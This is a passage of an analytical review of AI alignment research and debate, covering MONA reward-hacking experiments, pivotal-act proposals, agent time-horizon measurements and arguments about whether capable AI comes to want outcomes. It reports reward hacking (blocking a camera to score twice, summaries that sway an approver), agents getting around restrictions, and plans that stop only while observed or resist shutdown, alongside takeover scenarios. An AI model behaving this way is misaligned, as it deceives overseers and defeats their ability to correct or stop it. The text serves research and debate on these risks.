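The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The system earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole, but is supposed to push in just one. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so a system that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), Heath, an independent researcher, recalculated the results for neural networks from data DeepMind had released. The network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5 per cent of the time, and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA,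 the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. The recalculation confirms the published contrast but is not a fresh replication.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the MONA network avoided blocking the camera only because it had never discovered the trick. They started one network from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior.

These results are strong, but the settings were small. The language model's tasks had only two steps, and the designers knew about the grid's hidden trick. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected answers to its tests.

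### Trading the supervisor's foresight for a longer horizon

Camera Dropbox provides the most direct evidence about where the forecasting happens. The approval came from an algorithm that had already calculated the best way to push in a single box from every position. MONA's network did not have to learn where each move would lead, because the approval already included that information.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the approval and the training horizon, using a simpler learning method on the same grid. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough. When they added noise to the approval, the system needed a longer horizon to perform well, and when they removed the approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. As the conservation claim predicts, training had to account for more distant consequences when the supervisor provided less foresight. At long enough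 horizons, the system began to block the camera.

Heath tried approval from a less reliable source, a pair of simple classifiers trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and hacking. In the best run the network never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, and Heath points out that a system that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result doesn't show much about learned approval, because the network had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most configurations only once.

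A supervisor could avoid forecasting by waiting to see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, from roughly the safest to one identical to ordinary reinforcement learning.

| What the supervisor does before approving an action | Source of information about consequences |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help her finish the task herself | Her own forecast |
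| Predicts how useful it will be if the system carries on | Her forecast of the system |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Someone else's forecast |
| Finishes the task herself in a simulator | A trial of her own behaviour |
| Lets the system finish it in a simulator | A trial of the system's behaviour |
| Lets the system finish it in the real world | The actual result |

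They tested something close to the fourth method on the loan task. They gave each summary to an unchanging copy of the model and based the approval on that copy's decision, rather than judging the summary directly. Each score still affected only one step, but the hacking came back because the system learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decision. Hindsight, which Christiano had counted among Hugh's resources, can therefore undo the protection. A prediction market has a similar risk, since traders might notice the hidden clue and bet on a high reward without reporting the problem.

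### How far results can exceed the supervisor's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a system trained with MONA can do better than its supervisor. If the supervisor's approval is an accurate estimate of how well an expert would do from the next situation onwards, the system performs at least as well as the expert from every starting point.

For example, suppose a driver's journey takes her 90 minutes and has three junctions, at each of which she habitually takes a road ten minutes slower than the alternative. She can accurately judge how long she would need from any junction. A system that minimises the time to the next junction plus her estimate for the rest will take the faster road each time and arrive in 60 minutes, while a perfect imitator of her would take 90.

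Now suppose a five-minute detour at the start would let the system collect a pass for a tunnel that saves 20 minutes later. The driver never uses the tunnel, so her estimate for the rest of the journey is the same with or without the pass. The detour therefore seems to waste five minutes, and the system skips it. The system would collect the pass if her estimates accounted for how it would use the pass, but then she would have to foresee that use or learn about it from a trial.

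A system trained with MONA can therefore exceed its supervisor's skill, but it has no systematic way to find plans whose early steps make sense only because of later steps the supervisor doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder. A system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no human supervisor would have approved of it beforehand. Partly because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes could still do only limited harm. They intended it for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

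## Pivotal acts and other plans with many hidden problems

A supervisor can only approve plans whose value she can see. Yudkowsky thinks that the most important job for a powerful AI is a pivotal act and that no person knows how to do one, so no supervisor could supply the foresight for it. He put the pivotal act to evhub as a test case in November 2021.

### Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act

Two months earlier, in his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky described what he expected to happen after somebody builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). At best, only a few organisations would have it for the first three months to two years, and all of them would choose not to make it intelligent enough to destroy the world. After that, too many others would have it for that restraint to last. For humanity to survive, somebody would have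 to use an early AGI to prevent anyone from making one that could destroy the world.

*AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky, co-founder of the AI safety institute MIRI, rejected two easier plans. The first was for all the leading developers to hold back. Yudkowsky argued that this would only delay the danger, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. In his view, only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the deadline. The second plan was to build an AI too weak to do harm. Such an AI would be safe, he argued, but it could not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

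He also thinks people cannot perform the act without an AI, because otherwise they could do it now. His usual example is releasing self-replicating nanomachines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, and calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power required. He has a different act in mind that would be easier to carry out safely, though equally unacceptable politically. He did not name it in that conversation, so readers cannot check how many hidden problems it would run into.

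This case assumes that developers will lose control of any sufficiently intelligent AGI unless they first solve a very hard technical problem, that they have little time, and that governments will not enforce a halt. One can question each assumption separately, and the last is a forecast about politics. A pivotal act would also give a small group enormous power over everyone else, and a group that wrongly believed its AI was safe could cause the catastrophe it meant to prevent.

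Yudkowsky accepts very large risks because he thinks the alternative is almost certain death. He wrote that he would take an AGI that carries out a pivotal task if it had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who thinks humanity has a good chance of surviving without such an act should reject that risk.

### Strong enough to work and too weak to be dangerous

Yudkowsky argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to perform a pivotal act. In his view, stopping everyone else from building AGI takes a lot of power, and the other developers are about as capable as the one trying to stop them. The AI would therefore have to do something that people are not close to working out for themselves.

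He also argues that a system can become good at chess without much danger because it can lose millions of games in training with little harm. Nobody could let it fail a million times at building nanotechnology, and people would notice failed attempts to burn all GPUs long before the thousandth. The AI would have to succeed at something unlike anything it had practised. Selection and habit are least able to replace forecasting under these conditions, so a pivotal act of this kind is a good case for the conservation claim.

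The argument is weaker as a proof that no safe act exists. People have looked for one and failed, which is some evidence, but *AGI Ruin* gives no general reason why every sufficient act must resemble nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky described an imaginary exception. Suppose aliens would trade us a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. He told Ngo that a "shallow mind" might then save the world by learning very many proof patterns from practice and searching deeply among them. He was not sure this would work, but his understanding of intelligence did not rule it out.

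The proof would be extremely hard to find, but a computer could check each attempt immediately, and a wrong attempt would do no harm. Yudkowsky's objection to weak acts therefore applies to the acts people could actually use, not to weak systems doing very hard things.

### Fifty hidden problems

Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of how much a pivotal act would depend on responding to events. Suppose the act could run into 50 hidden problems, each of which is present with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and is fatal if nothing responds to it. A fixed plan succeeds only if none of the problems is present, which has probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

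Now suppose a system deals with 98 per cent of the problems that arise. Each potential problem then ruins the plan with probability 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90 per cent.

In general, with n potential problems that each have probability p, and a system that answers a share a of those that arise, the probability of success is

(1 − p(1 − a))ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − a))

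On average, np(1 − a) problems go unanswered. To succeed nine times in ten, a system must keep this average down to about 0.1.

| Potential problems | Chance that each is present | Fixed plan succeeds | Answering 90% | Answering 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 35% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 61% | 95% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 61% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 2 in 100 million | 22% | 74% |
| 200 | 0.1 | less than 1 in a billion | 13% | 67% |

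Nobody has measured these inputs for any pivotal act, and the answer depends heavily on them. A fixed plan has a reasonable chance if the problems are rare. If there are 200, even a system that misses only one in fifty fails a third of the time.

The fixed plan's chance of success depends as much on whether the problems are independent as on their number and probability. Suppose all 50 problems have a single cause that is present one time in ten. Each problem still has probability 0.1, but they all occur together, so the plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A milder correlation is more realistic. Suppose each problem has a 2 per cent chance in the eight projects out of ten where conditions are favourable, and a 42 per cent chance in the other two. The average is still 10 per cent per problem, but the plan succeeds 29 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent if the problems were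 independent.

But opponents defending their chips would look for the one problem in fifty that the system can't solve and create it on purpose.

The arithmetic also doesn't show that the responses need foresight, since a 50-line manual is enough if the problems are known and have separate remedies. Even an incomplete manual helps a great deal. A manual that covers 49 of the problems succeeds 90 per cent of the time, as often as the system that answers 98 per cent of them. Covering 45 gives a 59 per cent chance of success, and covering 40 gives 35 per cent. The case for taking along a reasoner therefore depends on problems that interact or that nobody could list beforehand, and a project that nobody has attempted before probably has many of these.

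### How AI agents fare as tasks get longer

AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, provide some evidence about long plans. The best-known measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

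Horizons have since grown much longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR cautioned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a simple model fitted the original data. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, so an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each further minute of the task, measured in human working time. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the time horizon is the agent's half-life. One explanation Ord suggested is that a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and longer tasks have more steps. This is the same calculation as for hidden problems,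 with the number of problems proportional to the length of the task.

On this model, an agent with a 110-minute half-life has about one chance in 3.7 million of finishing a task that takes a person 40 hours. The model also predicts that the horizon for 80 per cent success is about a third of the horizon for 50 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close to this ratio. METR's March 2026 estimates, as reported in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), were about 20 minutes for 80 per cent success and 55 minutes for 50 per cent.

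An agent with a 16-hour half-life would have a 99 per cent success rate only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Anyone who wants an AI to attempt a pivotal act would presumably want a success rate above 50 per cent, so the headline 50 per cent horizons greatly overstate how long a plan one could entrust to these agents.

Ord has since stopped assuming a constant hazard rate. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts, later analyses fitted curves with a shape parameter κ. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is lower. One analyst, Hamilton, found a κ of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. On a task ten times as long as its 50 per cent horizon, an agent succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time if κ is 1, 2 per cent if κ is 0.75, and 20 per cent if κ is 0.37, the human value.

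*Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that curves like these cannot show that people, and to a lesser extent AI agents, become less likely to fail as they work because they learn about the task and fix what goes wrong. A mix of easy and hard tasks could also produce such curves. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, with a constant hazard in each. Across all tasks, the agent's success rate drops by 28 per cent as task length increases from zero to one hour, but by only 7 per cent from nine to ten hours. The rate falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind, not because the agent has improved. To separate the two explanations, researchers need repeated runs on the same task.

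The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a longer task need not contain proportionally more hidden problems.

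### Long tasks without hidden problems

A task can be long without requiring any planning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built such a task to isolate execution, the ability to carry out a plan that someone else supplies. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words. At each turn the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total, so it never had to decide what to do next.

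If every step succeeds with probability p and no error is ever repaired, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A small improvement in reliability can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete without an error. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right has an even chance of completing 693.

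Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When Qwen3-32B answered without writing out any reasoning, it was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models were less affected by the length of the record, but no less affected by errors in it.

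Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they may have avoided the problem by ignoring their mistakes rather than by finding and correcting them.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If all steps were equally reliable and GPT-5 corrected none of its errors, it made about one error in 9,750 steps. The task did not require it to forecast anything. More reliable execution could also explain part of the growth in time horizons, so a long horizon is not in itself a measure of foresight.

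### Noticing and repairing errors

Sinha and colleagues counted a run as a failure after a single mistake, whereas an agent can recover from mistakes and still succeed under METR's measure of horizons. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and to improvements in adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Recovery from mistakes is therefore only part of their explanation.

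We cannot tell from the horizon alone how much repair contributes to it. Suppose one agent runs into a potentially fatal problem every ten minutes and repairs nine out of ten, while another runs into one every hundred minutes and repairs none. Both have a half-life of 69 minutes. The first agent's half-life doubles if it learns to repair 19 out of 20, and the second agent's half-life doubles if it runs into problems half as often.

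Checking one's own work can also do harm. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that models asked to reconsider their answers sometimes spoil correct ones. For example, suppose a check fixes 90 per cent of wrong steps and ruins 1 per cent of right ones. It would lower an agent's error rate from 5 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, but it would slightly raise an error rate of 1 per cent, to 1.09 per cent. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators count both the errors an agent repairs and the correct answers it spoils.

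Software rarely works the first time, so an agent could hardly complete work that takes a skilled human 16 hours without repairing anything. This supports the argument's first premise, that robust success needs different behaviour in different circumstances. It gives less support to the claim that such success needs far-reaching forecasts, because a programmer, human or artificial, can run a test, read the error message and change one line, like the driver who meets a barrier within sight of each fork. Mistakes in software are usually visible at once and easy to undo. The worst mistakes in a pivotal act would be neither, so the agents' record is a poor guide to whether local repair would be enough there.

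### From chess to taking over the galaxy

Between a software task and a pivotal act, there must be some point at which an AI needs the kind of reasoning that Yudkowsky fears. In his comment on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo asked where it lies. His full list of tasks was:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers
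- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

Ngo thought the dialogue's argument, that most workable plans involve consequentialism, clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem, and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede it for the galaxy, and wanted to know what changes between those cases and the galaxy.

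A commenter suggested that a task is safe if it is easy or isolated from the real world, which would explain why a system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis safely but not build a large company. Ngo replied that this did not explain why the line between safe and unsafe tasks should fall at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter pointed out that it matters how an AI makes a billion dollars. A special-purpose program might do it by trading shares, but an AI selling a real product against strong competitors would have to outwit people, and it might then realise that it could outwit its makers.

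Others objected that even asking an AI to win at chess is unsafe if the AI is powerful enough, because it might blackmail or drug the grandmaster. Ngo agreed but thought this irrelevant. He was asking how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task would be, and a chess program can beat grandmasters without such schemes.

No single measure of difficulty ranks these tasks, but the conditions that make foresight necessary partly answer Ngo. In chess, the whole position is visible, the rules never change, and a program can lose any number of games. A mathematical proof involves no hidden facts about the outside world. A company faces many of these conditions, but its founders get quick feedback from customers and can survive most mistakes. In a takeover, opponents react, many facts are hidden, and a failed attempt may be the last. On this view, no sharp line divides the tasks, and two acts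 with equally large results could need very different amounts of foresight.

### A system that is good at science and poor at seizing power

Ngo hoped that the first AI able to perform a pivotal task would be much better at that task than at taking over the world. He compared this to watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans took over without solving it because their intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI could be better at mathematics than at building civilisations. Ngo did not expect such an AI to be narrow by present standards, and he accepted that at some level of ability even a system's weakest skills would be enough for a takeover.

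In the conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo added that evolution had hardly optimised human brains for science, so an Einstein-level scientist should be easier to build than a comparably skilled politician or conqueror. Yudkowsky agreed "in a certain broad sense", but said Ngo would overestimate how far the two abilities can be separated until he understood what they have in common. He gave the example that one cannot build a system that drives red cars very well but has no ability to drive blue ones.

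The two also disagreed about which scientific task to choose. Ngo proposed using AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than using it for nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

The conservation claim is consistent with both views. If designing a nanosystem requires forecasts about molecules, some part of the process must make those forecasts, but a system could make them without being able to predict how a government would respond to a threat. Whether it also learns to predict governments depends on how developers train it. Ngo took GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as evidence for his view because it could do some reasoning but was hardly an agent. Developers have since turned newer language models into the agents that METR tests. This suggests that the step from reasoning to acting over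 long periods is smaller than he hoped, though being good at software is still far from being able to seize power.

### Searching small molecules without planning ahead

Another way to avoid a dangerous planner is to give the AI a question that doesn't involve the wider world. One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* proposed a brute-force search through arrangements of about 100 atoms, like the one Hobson had described in the 2021 thread.

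The commenter explained that such a search would not favour a molecule that harms people, because the program tests each molecule only in a simulated vacuum or standard mixture of gases. A drug that made people care less about AI risk might help some AI in the long run, but the simulation contains no people, so that effect can't raise the molecule's score.

This is a sound reason to expect a search to be free of far-reaching aims, but no real computer could carry out the search as described. Even if the program only had to choose one of four elements for each of 100 fixed positions, there would be about 10⁶⁰ possible arrangements. A practical version would need shortcuts, and would probably have to learn which arrangements are promising. As in Hobson's scheme, somebody would still have to foresee what the assembled machines would do. Nanomachines that hunt for GPUs would also have to work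 in the open air, among people who want to stop them.

Another comment gave two conditions for using a limited tool in a pivotal act. The environment the tool reasons about must be small enough for the tool's makers to specify exactly what they want, and the tool must be unable to infer that a larger environment exists. The molecule search meets both conditions, but the rest of the plan probably does not.

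Soares knew of no pivotal act simple enough to carry out without a live reasoner. Korzekwa, the commenter who had wondered about instructions for beating a chess expert, was more hopeful that an AI that only finds shallow patterns might enable one. Soares replied that he had not yet found an act that needs only shallow reactions as events unfold, but encouraged people to look for very specific examples. Such an act could still respond to hidden problems, so it would satisfy the argument's first premise without any far-reaching forecast during the act itself.

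### A process spread over many institutions

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a 2022 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, questions whether a pivotal change has to be a single act. Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that anything able to transform the world alone is too powerful for weakness to make it safe, but he took this as a reason not to rely on a single actor. Humanity could reach the same outcome through what he called a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each make part of the change.

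His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become far more secure and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some organisations designed the devices and various governments separately installed them.

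Critch objects to single pivotal acts mainly because planning one causes problems before anyone performs it. A laboratory that plans to burn everyone else's chips frightens its rivals, who then hurry to build powerful AI first. It also has to recruit people who are willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its managers might worry that one of them will leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company. A shared process can proceed in steps without causing these problems. Critch admitted that it would involve many coordination problems, and he didn't predict that humanity would solve them.

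Yudkowsky replied under the post that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. Another hidden problem raised in the comments was that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated and frequently updated, so a very capable AI could probably hack it. One commenter doubted that such pulse devices could work without explosives. If they needed explosives, a false alarm about a computer in another country could mean firing a missile at it.

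These objections to the example are serious, but they apply less to the general idea. A pivotal process would still need to deal with its hidden problems, so the conservation claim applies to the process as a whole. But the reasoning could be spread over many people, agencies and AI systems, none of which has to foresee the whole course of events, and much of it could happen after the results of earlier steps are known.

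Suppose the 50 hidden problems are divided into ten stages of five. A fixed plan has a 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, chance of getting through a stage on each attempt. Suppose also that a failed stage does no lasting harm, so the institutions can try it again, and that each attempt meets a fresh set of circumstances. With up to six attempts at every stage, they have about a 95 per cent chance of completing all ten, even though no attempt involves any foresight. A fixed plan for the single act had a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through the same problems.

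Yudkowsky would reject both suppositions. A failed stage may do lasting harm if it involves an AI able to kill everyone. An obstacle that is a permanent fact about the world will still be there at the next attempt, so somebody has to work out a different approach. Retrying would also take more than four years, since the ten stages need about 17 attempts on average, at three months each, one after another. Yudkowsky's deadline was between three months and two years, so Critch's institutions would have to begin long before anyone had AGI, or work on several stages at once.

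## Whether reasoning about distant effects brings goals about them

The conservation claim covers forecasting distant results but doesn't extend to having goals about them. People who fear powerful planners usually add that a system able to foresee and secure distant results will also have goals about them, and will pursue those goals even when people want it to stop. In 2021, evhub accepted this "by default but not by necessity". Later writers have tried to explain why this would be the default and how a system might avoid it.

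### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

Nate Soares set out the case in 2023 in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. Critics had pointed out that language models did not seem to want anything, and asked when the people who had expected goal-directed AI would change their minds. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as carrying out a large, novel engineering project or writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He considered these two observations more or less the same fact.

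In his "behaviorist sense", a system wants an outcome if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to describe it in terms of goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

A system working on a long task has to keep pursuing the same target after each surprise. If it chased something new after every obstacle, it would rarely reach its original target. Soares admitted that the connection between succeeding at long tasks and "wanting" things seemed almost tautological. It nearly is, because his definition of "wanting" is close to robust success.

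Soares goes further and expects an AI to end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded. Early humans behaved as though they wanted as many descendants as possible, but birth control revealed that they wanted other things, such as good meals and admiring friends, which used to lead to descendants. He also expects an AI to use its skill at removing obstacles against people who try to shut it down, because they too stand between the AI and its target. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky presented the link between wanting and succeeding to a general audience.

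Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agreed with the main point but reviewed the post unfavourably. He noted that people worried about AI are glad that language models don't pursue long-term goals on their own, but that investors consider this a fault and pay engineers to fix it. Still, he thought the post didn't prove that disaster would follow. He suggested that an AI might want to finish its task but care more about acting with integrity, or that its makers might design its motivations so that they never favour turning against people. Developers could also keep people in the loop and not build systems that pursue long-term goals by themselves.

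### Changing the destination

A satellite navigation program finds a new route after every road closure, so a driver who follows it reaches the airport from anywhere on the map. The program and driver together "want" to reach the airport, in Soares's sense of the word. But the program does nothing to prevent the driver from entering a different address, and if she does, it directs her there just as persistently.

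Paul Christiano raised this kind of case in the comments on *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. A system that can answer well which action would produce the most X, and then which would produce the most Y, may simply be good at predicting what actions lead to. Christiano argued that the usual case for AI risk depends on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. In his view, the argument moves from a harmless meaning of "want" to a dangerous one without justifying the step.

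Soares's defenders replied that a system that wants whatever its prompt specifies still wants something. One of them distinguished whether a system can do X without wanting Y from whether it can do X without wanting anything at all, and said Soares denies only the second. This is a fair reading of his post, but it makes the conclusion much less alarming, because a goal that users can reset is far less dangerous than one they can't.

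Chess programs suggest that persistence can also be confined to one domain. A commenter pointed out that a program that plans skillfully to win will do nothing if its opponent turns over the board. Its goal is checkmate within the game, and it has no goals about anything outside it.

Other commenters proposed keeping the long-term goal outside the model. A person or a simple program would ask the model at each step which action is best, as a manager with long-term plans redirects employees who think only about the current job. As with the script in Veedrac's story, the model alone may have no worrying goal even though the model and the program together have one. One commenter expected that as tasks get harder, people will let such combined systems overcome more obstacles on their own, which could make the systems dangerous even if no network in them has goals about the world. Keeping the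 goal outside the model is still useful, because people can read and edit a goal in a program more easily than one inside a network.

These disagreements are hard to settle by experiment. One commenter gave a 70 per cent chance that by the end of 2025 AI could write novels that readers would prefer to a random novel from an American bookshop at least half the time. He also predicted that AI could do such long tasks without general goals that carry over from one situation to another. Another commenter replied that people disagreed mainly about whether the AI would still be a mere tool, and that nobody had explained how to measure that.

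### Plans that stop only for people

Leo Gao, who proposed that every goal requires some minimum of consequentialism, also gave a reason to expect successful plans to resist interruption. Some plans are likely to reach a goal whatever happens. A slightly larger set also includes plans that are likely to reach it unless someone tries to stop them. Developers want a plan that overcomes every other disturbance but halts when people intervene. Gao thought such plans make up a tiny share of the larger set if simpler plans are given more weight, because an exception for human intervention is difficult to specify.

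If each extra bit halves a plan's weight, an exception that takes 10 bits to describe reduces the weight to about a thousandth, and one that takes 40 bits reduces it to about a trillionth. "Halt when this switch opens" might be a short exception. But an engineer who objects, a committee that cuts the budget and a thief who steals equipment all interfere with the plan, and it should yield to only some of them, so describing when to yield would probably take more bits.

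These weights describe plans before developers have tested any. If developers interrupt the system in a rehearsal, they can reject every plan that continues anyway, however much weight it had at first. The rehearsal won't expose a plan that stops only because stopping under observation helps it succeed later. Gao also considered this problem and thought it would be very hard to separate such plans from those that really accept interruption. His argument is good evidence that competence alone won't make a system stop when asked, but it doesn't show that developers can't train a system to stop. How hard that training is depends on how well developers can detect pretence.

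Gao also doubted that developers could avoid the problem by making the planner weaker. If they weaken it too much, most of the plans that still succeed might begin by building a stronger AI and giving it the task.

### Knowing about a strategy without considering it

Suppose an AI is working on a six-month machine-learning research project and needs more chips. It knows enough about computer security to break into a server and take over its chips. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, the alignment researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discuss whether it would try.

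Gillen had claimed that a highly capable AI will have long-term goals that stay the same in every context. MacDermott thought that high capability implies only that an AI *can* work towards goals, while the context may determine which goals it pursues, if any. He distinguished how much a system knows from how much of that knowledge it uses when looking for ways to reach a goal. For example, a system might search ahead to choose its chess moves but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect. Similarly, it might know how to break into a server but never think of doing so to finish its research, rather than thinking of it and rejecting it because of a rule.

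Gillen answered that research is largely noticing that something is missing and finding a way to get it, and that a system that had practised this in thousands of different situations would probably do the same when it ran short of chips. He said that in any novel six-month project, he could find more than ten parts that differed more from the training data than the plan to get chips did. MacDermott couldn't refute this, but he wasn't sure that their intuitive idea of "different" matched the way networks generalise.

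MacDermott also doubted that more capable systems do more searching. He thought they might depend more on memorised judgements and habits that work well together, and that these could apply unevenly. Some language models, for instance, can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, can't name her son. Gillen accepted that some facts are harder to retrieve, but thought the habit of looking for whatever is missing would be general.

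They then considered an AI trained to do research in one scientist's style. MacDermott expected this training to change which ideas occurred to the AI without changing its goal. Gillen replied that after months of work, the AI might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and deliberately correct this. A restriction that exists only as a habit could disappear the same way. He thought an AI could have a stable rule against some strategies if the rule were part of its goals, but giving it such a rule would be about as hard as giving it the right goal.

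A commenter on the dialogue suggested letting an AI reconsider its methods but not its deeper aims. Gillen agreed that this restriction was possible, but expected it to require a deep understanding of the AI's internals. The restriction would have to hold through six months of work on a very hard problem while actively obstructing a solution.

Gillen's argument is most convincing for projects that need many new ideas, because a system with narrow habits would get stuck on them. MacDermott's is more convincing for work that resembles the system's training. Investigations in 2026, including OpenAI's and METR's, found that AI agents sometimes treated restrictions as obstacles to their tasks. This is evidence against assuming that dangerous strategies will never come up. But an agent that gets around a restriction during one task may have no goal that outlasts the task, so the findings don't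 establish Gillen's original claim that goals stay the same in every context.

### Goals that change along the way

People complete long projects even though many of their goals do not last. A commenter on Soares's post wrote that she had liked food and warmth since birth, but many of her other wants came and went without any effort to preserve them. She compared them to a business that sells apple pies while that is profitable and then closes, without anyone trying to keep it going forever.

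Someone replied that selling pies is only a means to money or status, which people do continue to want. She answered that many human wants don't divide neatly into means and ends. A Go player values elegant moves for their own sake, but the player's sense of what is elegant changes as they learn what works. She suspected that wants of this kind might be more basic than fixed goals and more likely to appear in AI, but she knew of no simple mathematics for them.

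A long task doesn't always require a fixed goal. A student may start a doctorate on one question, finish it on another and still succeed. Yudkowsky's nanosystem, however, has to produce a *specifically chosen* result, so its designer can't change the target halfway. A system with a 5 per cent chance of changing its target at each obstacle would have only about an 8 per cent chance of keeping the original through fifty obstacles. Even so, a system that kept its target throughout a project could drop it once the project was finished.

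### Wanting something to stay true throughout

Byrnes has argued that a capable AI could care about more than how things end up. Suppose an AI wants its user to have power eventually. It might lock him up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible and hand it over later. Suppose a second AI wants him to *keep* power throughout. Locking him up would immediately defeat that goal, and the AI would presumably let him correct it. Both AIs can foresee distant effects equally well. Byrnes offered this as a simplified illustration, not as a plan for making AI safe.

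Byrnes had also written that Yudkowsky and some others seemed to expect superintelligent AI to care purely about the distant future, at least as a strong default. In 2025 comments, Gillen objected that the writings Byrnes cited didn't support this. Another commenter said that in Yudkowsky's theory, an agent can have preferences about the whole course of events, not just the final state. Byrnes wasn't convinced, but he added a caveat to his article and stopped making the claim. He and Gillen largely agreed that capable AI could have mixed preferences.

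They still had to consider whether such preferences would last. Gillen pointed out that an AI with a preference against *personally* committing murder might build a successor that lacks it, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive will build successors that want the same. He compared the first preference to disgust at picking up insects, which doesn't stop a person from asking someone else to do it. Wanting the user to keep power avoids this problem because it is about the state of the world, regardless of who brings that state about.

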